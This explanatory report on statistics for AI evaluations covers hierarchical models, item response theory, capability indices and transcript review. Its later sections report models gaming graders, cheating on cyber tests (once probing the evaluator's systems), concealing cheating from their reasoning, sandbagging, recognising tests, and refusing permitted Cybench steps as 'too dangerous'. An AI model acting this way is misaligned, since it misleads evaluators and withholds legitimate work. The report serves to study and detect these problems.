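Suppose a safety test covers ten areas and a model passes 60% of the tasks overall. One area has only four tasks, and the model passes them all. Four tasks are too few to justify reporting 100% for that area, but reporting 60% would ignore the four passes. A hierarchical model estimates the areas and the overall average together, and gives each area a value between its own result and the average. This is called partial pooling. If the overall average counts as much as six tasks, the estimate for the small area is (4 + 6 × 0.6) / 10, or 76%. An area with 90 passes out of 100 would only move to 88%. In a real analysis, the data help determine how much weight the average gets, which is more when the areas have similar results.

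Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, built AISI's version of this method. It describes the odds of success as a combination of effects:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …

Each X is a feature of the run, such as which model was tested, how hard the task was or how many reasoning steps the model could use. Each β is the size of that feature's effect, which can vary between areas and tasks. An evaluator could use this to estimate whether extra reasoning helps more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method particularly for agent tests with fewer than 20 results, where each run may cost hundreds of dollars.

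Bayesian analysis suits decisions based on a threshold. If a developer's safety policy applies once a model passes 25% of a test of dangerous capabilities, it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as alarming. If a model passes 52 of 200 tasks, a simple analysis gives roughly a 65% chance that its true score is above 25%. The developer can then decide how much risk to accept.

Partial pooling relies on the areas being reasonably alike. If the model is exceptionally good in the area with four tasks, the estimate of 76% is too low, and that could be the area a safety team most needs to know about. The team should also look at the raw results and run more tasks in any area where a high score would be alarming.

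Luettgau and colleagues contrast their hierarchical method with simple tests that average the data first. It differs less from Miller's methods, which handle grouped and paired data. For 200 questions in equal groups, the two approaches should give similar answers, and Miller's is easier to check. Hierarchical models are most useful when the data are sparse, uneven or nested at several levels. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports tests in which a related model, using five attempts per task, closely matched the results from 80.

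Keller and colleagues applied the same family of statistical models to the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it required more assumptions. Like the item response models used to link different tests, it also estimates how hard each question is. According to NIST, those estimates bore little relation to the question writers' difficulty labels.

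### What Inspect computes

| Method | In Inspect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary standard error | `stderr()`, included with most scorers |
| Interval for an average | `ci()` |
| Clustered standard error | `stderr(cluster=...)`; also an option for both kinds of interval |
| Bootstrap | `bootstrap_stderr()`, or as an option in `ci()` |
| Wilson interval | `ci_wilson()` |
| Paired comparison of two models | No built-in metric |
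| Number of items needed | No built-in metric |
| Hierarchical model | No built-in metric; HiBayES is a separate package |

The UK AI Security Institute recommends `ci_wilson()` for right-or-wrong scores, but the evaluation's author has to add it. By default, the reported standard error for a model that gets 10 out of 10 is zero. The author also has to specify which questions are grouped together, because the software can't detect, for example, that four questions share a document.

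Inspect correctly averages repeated attempts at each item before it calculates the standard error. If a researcher turns this averaging off, `stderr()` treats 200 questions with five attempts each as 1,000 independent results. In the example, the standard error would then be 1.4 points instead of 2.8.

Inspect's logs contain the score for every item, so a researcher can make the paired comparison with a few lines of code. AISI's *HiBayES* reads the same logs and fits the hierarchical models.

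### What the error bar leaves out

All these methods measure random variation. If something in the evaluation pushes every score in one direction, a larger test will only make the wrong score look more certain. Suppose A's true score is 76%, but a fault in the set-up lowers its measured score by 6 points, to 70%. With 200 items, A's interval of 64% to 76% just includes the true score. With 2,000 items, the interval would be 68% to 72%, well below the true score.

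A score may be wrong because of the items, such as errors in the answer key or leaked questions, or because of the scorer. Studies cited by the UK AI Security Institute found that LLM judges tend to favour answers from their own model family. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating statistics directly from a judge's raw marks, because the resulting interval describes the judge's rating of the model rather than the model's actual performance. Judge error has to be corrected before the interval is calculated.

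Pairing removes a bias only if the bias affects both models equally. A token budget that is large enough for model A but too small for model B will distort the difference between their scores, and so will a prompt that suits only one of them.

Indeed's tests on MMLU-Pro included 717 biology questions, with five attempts at each. Llama 3 8B scored 17.4 points lower on them when the prompt asked it to reason step by step than when it answered directly. The interval for the drop was 14.8 to 19.9 points, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But the scoring program couldn't extract an answer from 31% of the step-by-step responses, compared with 2% of the direct ones, and marked all of those wrong. Much of the drop may therefore reflect the model's formatting rather than its knowledge of biology.

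## Placing different tests on one scale

A paired comparison only works if both models took the same test, and often they didn't. Suppose model X scores 90% on an easy test and model Y scores 40% on a hard one. Ranking them by percentage puts X first, but Y might have scored 95% on X's test. Averaging over several tests doesn't help if each model took different ones. A developer could raise its model's average by leaving out the hard tests, and a model's average will fall when a new, harder test is added, even though the model hasn't changed.

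School examiners have long had the same problem. PIRLS, an international study of children's reading, covers so much that each pupil answers only some of its questions. PIRLS's *Scaling Achievement Data* explains that the 2016 study relied on item response theory to describe the achievement of pupils who had answered different questions.

### Ability, difficulty and slope

Item response theory (IRT) takes a table of right and wrong answers and estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. In a common version, the chance of a right answer is:

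chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its slope. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If the slope is steep, that chance rises quickly with ability, so the question sharply separates strong test-takers from weak ones. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but uses the logarithm of human working time in place of an estimated difficulty.

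The formula can also describe a whole test, with the score in place of the chance of success. Solving it for ability gives:

θ = b + ln(score / (1 − score)) / a

Suppose the easy test has a difficulty of 0, the hard one has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 1. X's ability is then ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2, and Y's is 3 + ln(0.4 / 0.6), or 2.6. Y ranks higher despite its lower percentage. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 31% for X on the hard test and about 93% for Y on the easy one.

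Scores near 0% or 100% are poor evidence of ability. On a test with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 51% raises the estimated ability by 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.7. One wrong entry in the answer key can therefore change the estimate a lot for a model near the top. A perfect score would imply infinite ability, so the software needs a rule that pulls extreme estimates back towards ordinary values.

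### What links the tests

To compare the difficulty of two tests from their scores, we need a model that took both or a chain of other tests that connects them. Without either, low scores on one test could mean that it is hard or that only weak models took it.

Suppose model Z scored 82% on the easy test and 18% on the hard one. Z's ability is then 1.5 above the easy test's difficulty and 1.5 below the hard test's, so their difficulties are 3 apart. This assumes that both tests have a slope of 1. If the hard test's slope were 2, its difficulty would come out at 2.3 and Y's ability at 2.1, slightly below X's. To estimate the slope as well, we need at least one more model that took both tests and has a different ability from Z.

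Luck in Z's results also affects how the other models compare. If Z had scored 25% on the hard test, the tests would be only 2.6 apart, and X and Y would come out level. On a 50-question test, a difference of 7 percentage points could easily be sampling error. Using several linking models is much safer, preferably ones with middling scores on both tests.

The linking models also need similar conditions on each test. If Z had a budget of 1 million tokens on the easy test and 10 million on the hard one, the extra tokens would make the hard test look easier than it is, and the formula can't separate this effect from the test's actual difficulty.

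### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies this method to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They gave each model one capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then used software to adjust these values until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

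They used whole-benchmark scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable. One drawback is that the result depends on how the questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions and answers would be the same.

To link the tests well, the researchers included only models with results on at least four benchmarks, a minimum Epoch AI still requires. By June 2026 the index covered 41 benchmarks.

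The data don't determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale used the freezing and boiling points of water. The scale has no maximum, and an ECI of 150 isn't a percentage. The difference between two models' scores is what matters. In principle, a rise from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110.

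The highest score in November 2026 is 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6 Astra is next at 169. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 in September. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so a new result for one model can move the others. It also switched to a Bayesian method in November, but this moved scores by only about 1 point on average among models stronger than GPT-4, so new test results may explain part of Astra's gain. Scores should be compared within the same edition, because comparing Fable 5.2's new score with Astra's old one gives a lead of 8 points instead of 5.

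The uncertainty in a score can be as large as the gaps between leading models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method produces better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets Epoch state how likely one model is to be better than another. For example, Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability for Claude Fable 5.1. A different choice of benchmarks could change these figures.

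Some of the data also come from developers, who may report only their best results. Epoch reduces this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It can't fully correct for developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) do this more. Most scores on the newest benchmarks are still near zero, where they carry little information, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these tests are.

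The main benefit of the ECI is that it can track progress for longer than any one benchmark stays useful. Epoch reports that the best score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. This kind of finding needs caution. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change in speed.

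### The Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Averaging is reasonable here because the company gives each model the full set of tests, but this is expensive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that a full run for Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940 in June 2026, when the index combined ten tests.

A weighted average is easier to follow than the ECI. If a test has a weight of 10%, a model that scores 20 points higher on it gains 2 points overall. In the ECI, the effect of the same improvement depends on the test's difficulty and slope, which depend on how every other model did.

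But a weighted average can't connect the old tests to the new ones when the selection changes. If the company replaces an easy test with a hard one, every score drops even though no model has got worse. GPT-6 Astra has had at least three scores. noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* lists it at 61.2 on version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a score of 53 in September, and the company's page for the model gives 57.

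The gaps between models changed as well. On version 4.1.1, Astra was 4.5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the September announcement it was level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points ahead of Sol. Different model settings could explain some of the change, but models can be safely compared only on the same version.

### Whether knowledge and reasoning are separate

Both indices reduce a model to one number, which makes sense only if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that the professional standards for educational testing call for evidence of this kind before anyone treats a total score as a summary of ability.

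In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in September 2026. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and dropped four that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, leaving 48. They grouped the benchmarks under labels such as "knowledge", "reasoning" and "bias". If knowledge and reasoning are separate, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do.

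The knowledge and reasoning tests failed this check because their rankings agreed about as closely across the two labels as within them. Of the capability labels, only summarisation was distinct from the others.

The researchers then used IRT to look at individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted answers they had held back, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured how often the prediction ranked a right answer above a wrong one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using separate abilities raised this score by only 0.011 for a knowledge test and a reasoning test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests. So a reasoning test had, if anything, slightly more in common with a knowledge test than with another reasoning test.

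This doesn't show that knowledge and reasoning are the same thing. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a much larger model tends to be better at nearly everything. Similarly, if children aged 5 to 18 were tested on reading and arithmetic, the two rankings would agree closely because older children do better on both, but some of the 18-year-olds would still read well and struggle with arithmetic. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. A study of models with similar overall scores would be a better test of whether a model can be good at one skill and poor at the other.

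The safety labels had the opposite problem, in that tests with the same label often ranked models differently, especially tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. This isn't necessarily a fault, since safety can mean different things in different situations, but some tests do seem to have the wrong label. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests, yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report for a new model.

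The way a test is marked can be a better guide to how it ranks models than its label is. In a subset of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a label did. Tests that used an LLM judge produced particularly similar rankings. Format and subject are hard to separate completely, since refusal tests tend to need a judge and reasoning tests often don't. Still, agreement between two multiple-choice reasoning tests is weaker evidence that they measure reasoning than it seems.

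### One general factor, with exceptions

Ho and colleagues' results also support the idea of a general ability. With one capability value per model, their formula explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The capability values also predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks.

Models from the same developer tended to deviate from their predicted scores in similar ways. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who looked for the patterns that explain most of the differences between models. The main pattern was general ability, and the next was what he called "Claudiness", which means being strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

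Epoch has separate indices for mathematics and software. A score of 170 for mathematics means that a model did as well on those tests as Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 170. In September, Lee gave Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 167 for software. Astra led overall, but a company choosing a model to write code would have had reason to prefer Fable 5.1.

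A single number works even less well when the scale includes people as well as models. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a single index can't rank people above these models on one test and below them on the other, and replaces it with four skills.

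Autonomy is harder to place. Desai and colleagues used only tasks with a single question and answer, so their study provides no evidence about it. Time horizons rise with general capability, but this could be another case of two things growing together. The Princeton finding that agents' reliability lagged behind their accuracy is some evidence against treating autonomy as just more general capability. A general index could rise quickly while agents remained almost as likely as before to fail on a second attempt.

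I think one number is enough to show that this year's models are better than last year's. Scores for the relevant skill are much more useful for choosing between two leading models or deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised.

### Rating what each question demands

IRT estimates how hard a question is from models' answers to it, but doesn't show why it is hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* instead rates the demands of each question. For example, raters could score every question from 0 to 5 for how much knowledge it needs and how much reasoning. A question about the date of an obscure treaty might get 4 for knowledge and 0 for reasoning, while a logic puzzle about twelve suspects might get 0 for knowledge and 4 for reasoning. An evaluator could then estimate, on each scale, the level at which a model starts to fail.

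This makes the scores easier to interpret. If a model can handle reasoning up to level 4 but knowledge only up to level 2, a good reference library might help it more than extra thinking time. The ratings could also help predict how it would do on a question that no model has tried.

Demand ratings can also treat knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities, even if today's models improve at both together. But people may be wrong about what makes a question hard for a model, as NIST's results for GPQA Diamond suggest. The most useful check on demand ratings is whether they predict a model's results on questions outside the original analysis.

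### Three factors in eight safety tests

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies IRT to how models behave. The study, which the UK AI Security Institute published on 5 August, covers 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. A "correct" answer here is the response the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request, so a model with higher "ability" isn't necessarily more capable.

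The researchers first estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, then looked for a smaller number of underlying factors in the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They settled on three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks mark answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | LLM judges |
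| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-comparison model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching strings of text |

Models score well on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do worse on it. An average of all eight benchmarks would hide this. Since more of the benchmarks reward refusing than answering, a model could also raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind. Reporting separate scores for refusal and over-refusal avoids the problem.

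The last column of the table is a reason to be careful with the factors' names. The three factors correspond exactly to three kinds of marking, and Desai and colleagues found that marking can make tests look alike. This could explain why Do-Not-Answer, a test of refusing harmful requests, is grouped with a truthfulness test instead of with HarmBench. Marking the same answers with a single judge would show how much of the pattern remains. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries that still need validation, and say they can't clearly decide between two factors and three.

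### Getting a similar score from fewer questions

IRT can also save questions. The amount that a question reveals about a model's ability, called its information, is:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

P is the model's chance of answering correctly. With a slope of 1, a question the model has a 50% chance of getting right has an information value of 0.25. At 95% the value is about 0.05, so it takes about five such questions to learn as much. Doubling the slope quadruples the information. An adaptive test uses this to choose each question based on the answers so far, usually giving a harder question after a correct answer.

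Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the questions using three quarters of the models and tried the shortened tests on the rest. About ten adaptive questions were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which cut the number of questions by 97–99%. The resulting model rankings had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full tests.

Most of this saving comes from asking fewer questions, which a random ten would also achieve. Choosing the ten adaptively made the error 18–34% lower than with a random ten. With 25 questions the advantage shrank to 4–21%, and with 50, random questions did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing is therefore most useful when each question is expensive to run. If an evaluator can run 50 or 100 questions, a random sample is simpler and often just as good.

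The team also made a fixed test of 25 questions for each factor, 75 in all, or less than 2% of the full set. The fixed test helped most with truthfulness, where its correlation with the full ranking was 0.83, compared with 0.67 for random questions. The gain for contextual harm, from 0.87 to 0.89, was hardly worth the effort.

Questions chosen for their steep slopes can look good by luck, as can the best of 20 prompts. When the researchers split the models into two halves, the 25 AdvBench questions that were steepest for one half kept only 28% of their slope for the other. A rule that pulled extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%.

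The savings also come only after someone has calibrated the questions, which here meant collecting up to a million answers from 192 models. If newer models answer nearly all the chosen questions correctly, the evaluator has to calibrate a harder set.

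## Checking whether a run missed or inflated a capability

Putting tests on one scale doesn't correct errors in their scores. If a missing file makes a tenth of the tasks impossible, every model will look weaker than it is, and those tasks will just appear hard in the statistics. To find such a fault, someone has to examine the runs.

A test misses a capability when the model has it but the score doesn't show it. The task may be broken, the model may refuse, or the prompt, tools or budget may not suit the model. The model may also deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. In each case the log records a failure, just as it does for a model that tried properly and couldn't do the task.

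A test inflates a capability when the model passes by a shortcut the task's author didn't intend. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described two kinds in late 2025. In solution contamination, the model finds information during the run that gives away the answer, such as an online walkthrough. (Leaked questions in the training data have a similar effect, but a transcript seldom reveals them.) In grader gaming, the model exploits a gap in the automatic marking, for example by disabling a check that its code would fail.

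CAISI searched its old transcripts for shortcuts that had worked. It found them in at least 0.3% of transcripts from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and in a similarly small share from SWE-bench Verified. The share was at least 4.8% on its internal version of CVE-Bench, where the model has to exploit a particular software weakness, because some models crashed the server instead. These percentages count failed runs in the total, so the share of passes that used a shortcut is higher. For example, if models passed 40% of their CVE-Bench runs, 4.8% of all transcripts would be about one pass in eight.

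### Which transcripts to read

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for checking transcripts. An evaluator decides what to find out, organises the logs, reads some of them, narrows the question to specific signs, builds a scanner for those signs, checks the scanner against human labels and uses the results. The paper's authors include researchers from AISI, CAISI and METR.

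The researchers' worked example began with a surprisingly low score on Cybench. The agents had ten runs at each of 40 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run, so a tight budget was an unlikely cause. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring runs, they found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway, so the score partly measured the agents' willingness to do the tasks.

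Nobody can read every transcript of a large evaluation, so the evaluator has to choose which ones to read. Failures on tasks the model should manage may come from a broken tool or a refusal. A pass in suspiciously few steps may mean the model took a shortcut. Runs that stopped close to a limit are worth reading, as are cases where a model solved hard tasks and failed easy ones. The evaluator also needs some transcripts chosen at random, because a sample of suspicious runs can't show how common a problem is.

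Reading only failures biases the score upward, because reviewers find the mistakes in the evaluation that lowered the score but miss those among the passes that raised it. Reading 50 of model A's failures and 50 of model B's passes could reverse the ranking of two equally capable models.

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends logging what the grader saw, the rubric it used and its decision, so that readers can also see faults in the marking. Without these records, a reader may see that an answer was right but not why the grader rejected it.

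### Building and checking a scanner

AISI worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for searching the transcripts that nobody reads. It runs scanners over thousands of transcripts at once. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a ready-made scanner that looks for attempts to use missing tools. If many agents try to use the same missing tool, the evaluator can install it and see whether the score rises.

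In the Cybench example, Dubois and colleagues first searched the transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". This caught a few refusals but missed those worded differently. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories instead: no refusal, some refusal but real progress, avoidance of the task without open refusal, and persistent refusal with no attempt.

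Language models make odd mistakes when they review transcripts. Some have continued the hacking task instead of grading it. Others report things that aren't in the transcript, or lose track of the middle of a long one. Asking the model to explain its verdict and cite the relevant messages makes these mistakes easier to catch. CAISI's own tool sends each transcript to several models, which each give a confidence from 1 to 10. In the results above, an average of at least 5 counts as a detection. The tool became more reliable when the models also received the intended solution, presumably because a shortcut is hard to recognise without it.

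The scanner then needs to be checked against human labels. Dubois and colleagues did this with 400 labelled transcripts. The scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1 for detecting whether a refusal had occurred, and it chose the right category out of the four 99.0% of the time.

Those figures are probably better than most scanners will achieve, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise and one researcher did the labelling. After reviewing the results, the team also broadened one category to include agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable, then compared the scanner with the same validation set again. A fresh set of transcripts would have been a stricter test, for the same reason that the final score shouldn't come from items used to tune the prompt.

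Rare behaviour is harder to check for. Suppose 10 transcripts in 1,000 contain a shortcut, and a scanner catches 9 of them but also flags 2% of the transcripts without one. It will flag about 29 transcripts, 20 of them wrongly. A person can read all 29, but finding what the scanner missed is more difficult. If the reviewer reads 100 of the 971 unflagged transcripts and finds nothing, up to about 3% of the unflagged transcripts, or 29, could still contain a shortcut. Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broader scanner, such as one that flags any use of the internet, and reading what it finds.

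Even this approach is harder to apply to very long runs. ICML's *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote abstract, describes transcripts too large for experts to review consistently. In the speaker's method, experts first define the milestones and success criteria, then scanners collect the evidence for the experts to judge.

### Correcting the score

Suppose Northfield's model A made 450 attempts, three at each of the 150 final bugs, and passed 270 of them. A scan and some reading show that the model tampered with the tests in 18 of the passes and that the container had broken unnoticed in 27 of the failures.

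| Treatment | Passes out of 450 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As first scored | 270 | 60.0% |
| Count the 18 shortcuts as failures | 252 | 56.0% |
| Also rerun the 27 broken attempts, of which 15 pass | 267 | 59.3% |
| Also close the loophole and rerun the 18 shortcuts, of which 8 pass | 275 | 61.1% |

The third score is almost the same as the first, although the check changed the result of 33 attempts. An evaluator who saw only the totals might conclude that the runs had no problems. The corrections would not cancel out for every model, because a model that never tampered with the tests would only gain from the reruns.

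Rerunning the task is better than adjusting the marks when the evaluator has the resources. Only another attempt can show whether a model that took a shortcut could have solved the task properly. Closing a loophole changes the task, so model B has to attempt the repaired version too. Northfield should publish the original score beside the corrected one, with the number of attempts in each category, so that readers who disagree with a correction can undo it.

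### Rule-breaking in AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI published a study of how often models tried to break the rules of its cyber tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules and serves as a shortcut to the goal. The label doesn't imply an intention to deceive. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, and all five did so in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

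| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure is 67 of 475 runs, and the other percentages are consistent with 475 runs each. The 95% Wilson interval for GPT-5.4 is 11.3% to 17.5%, so the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be luck. The interval would be wider if many of the runs were repeats of the same tasks.

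These figures count attempts, so they don't measure how far AISI's published scores are inflated. AISI staff read transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and they know of no successful cheating that affected those results. CAISI's smaller percentages count shortcuts that worked, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the language model that searched the runs may have missed some attempts to cheat. AISI tested this monitor on examples of cheating that people had found, which are probably among the more obvious ones, so it may miss a larger share of the subtle ones. If the monitor caught 80% of all attempts and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true cheating rate would be 17.6%. If it also flagged 5% of the honest runs, the true rate would be 12.1%. The published rates are therefore lower bounds only if false alarms are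 rare. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce them.

Monitoring was still necessary because the models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat when asked, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, they may have misunderstood the rules. Their visible reasoning was also incomplete. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cases of cheating, because the model controls when it reasons at length, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the violation in 40% of its cases. A scanner has to check the models' actions as well as their reasoning to catch these cases.

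More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more. An evaluator therefore can't subtract a standard allowance for cheating from every model's score.

The rates also depend on the test. CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety benchmark meant to measure how often models take shortcuts, gives much higher figures. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating probabilities from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of the benchmark, says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. If so, two laboratories that word their rules differently may get different cheating rates from the same model.

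One of AISI's cases involved both kinds of error. A faulty set-up made a task impossible, so any legitimate attempt would have counted as a failure. The model kept looking for a workaround and tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert. Checking beforehand that every task has a solution would have prevented the false failure and removed one incentive to cheat.

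### One model, three time horizons

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of shortcuts can matter. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent. It calculated the 50% time horizon under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
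| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the first figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and the last is nearly seven working weeks. The model and its runs are the same in all three rows.

Counting the attempts as failures is the best of these options for a claim about what the model did within the rules. But it may understate what the model can do, since the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding weaknesses in METR's test, which is a skill, but not the one being measured.

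Excluding the attempts doesn't bias the result only if they resemble the rest, and the same is true of crashed items. Here, the exclusion removed all the data for several informative long tasks. With so few long tasks left, the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. The two larger estimates are also extrapolations, because they are well beyond the suite's longest task.

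METR trusted none of the three figures. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied. Using this outside evidence was reasonable, but it made the conclusion less independent. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

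METR published new results on 20 November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. Human scoring leaves no scoring program for a model to exploit, but it is slow and markers can disagree.

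### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. A model that recognises this may behave differently in ordinary use, so its results may not apply there.

A model that completes a difficult hacking task by the intended route is able to do it, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. A failure is less informative, because the model may have held back. In tests of conduct, such as whether an agent respects a rule about private records, good results are more doubtful than bad ones, since the agent may have complied only because it detected the test.

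METR observed substantial awareness of being evaluated in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment. That doesn't establish that the model withheld anything. A scanner can look for words such as "test" or "scenario", but it may flag ordinary programming uses of "test" and miss a model that recognises an evaluation without writing anything about it.

Some tests contain clues that they are tests. Dubois and colleagues describe one that researchers found in AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests, where error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". An evaluator who finds such a clue can run the same tasks with and without it. If the model scores 60% with the clue and 70% without it, the clue probably changed its behaviour. Equal scores are harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test both times.

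Another way to avoid the problem is to study real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched 8,600 transcripts of people working with coding agents, where there was no test to recognise. Such data are good for finding misbehaviour but much less useful for comparing capabilities, because people give different models different jobs and most of those jobs have no answer key.

Evidence that a model is holding back is usually indirect. The model may fail easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind, or improve sharply after a little extra training that is unlikely to have taught it the skill. Uneven knowledge or a bad prompt can also cause the first pattern, so the evaluator should rule these out before concluding that the model withheld its ability.

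A fall in detected misbehaviour can also be ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. If a later model showed far fewer visible faults, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Mazeika also raises the possibility that training may inadvertently teach models to hide shortcuts from monitors. A drop in the cheating rate from 12% to 2% shows better behaviour only if the monitor is still as good at catching the new model.

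### Known-answer checks

With an ordinary model, the evaluator can't tell how much a test has missed because they don't know the right result. A known-answer check avoids this problem by using models whose capability somebody already knows. One way to make such a model is to train it to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Suppose it scores 70% on a set of tasks with the password and 20% without it. A second team, which doesn't have the password, then tries to find out what the model can do.

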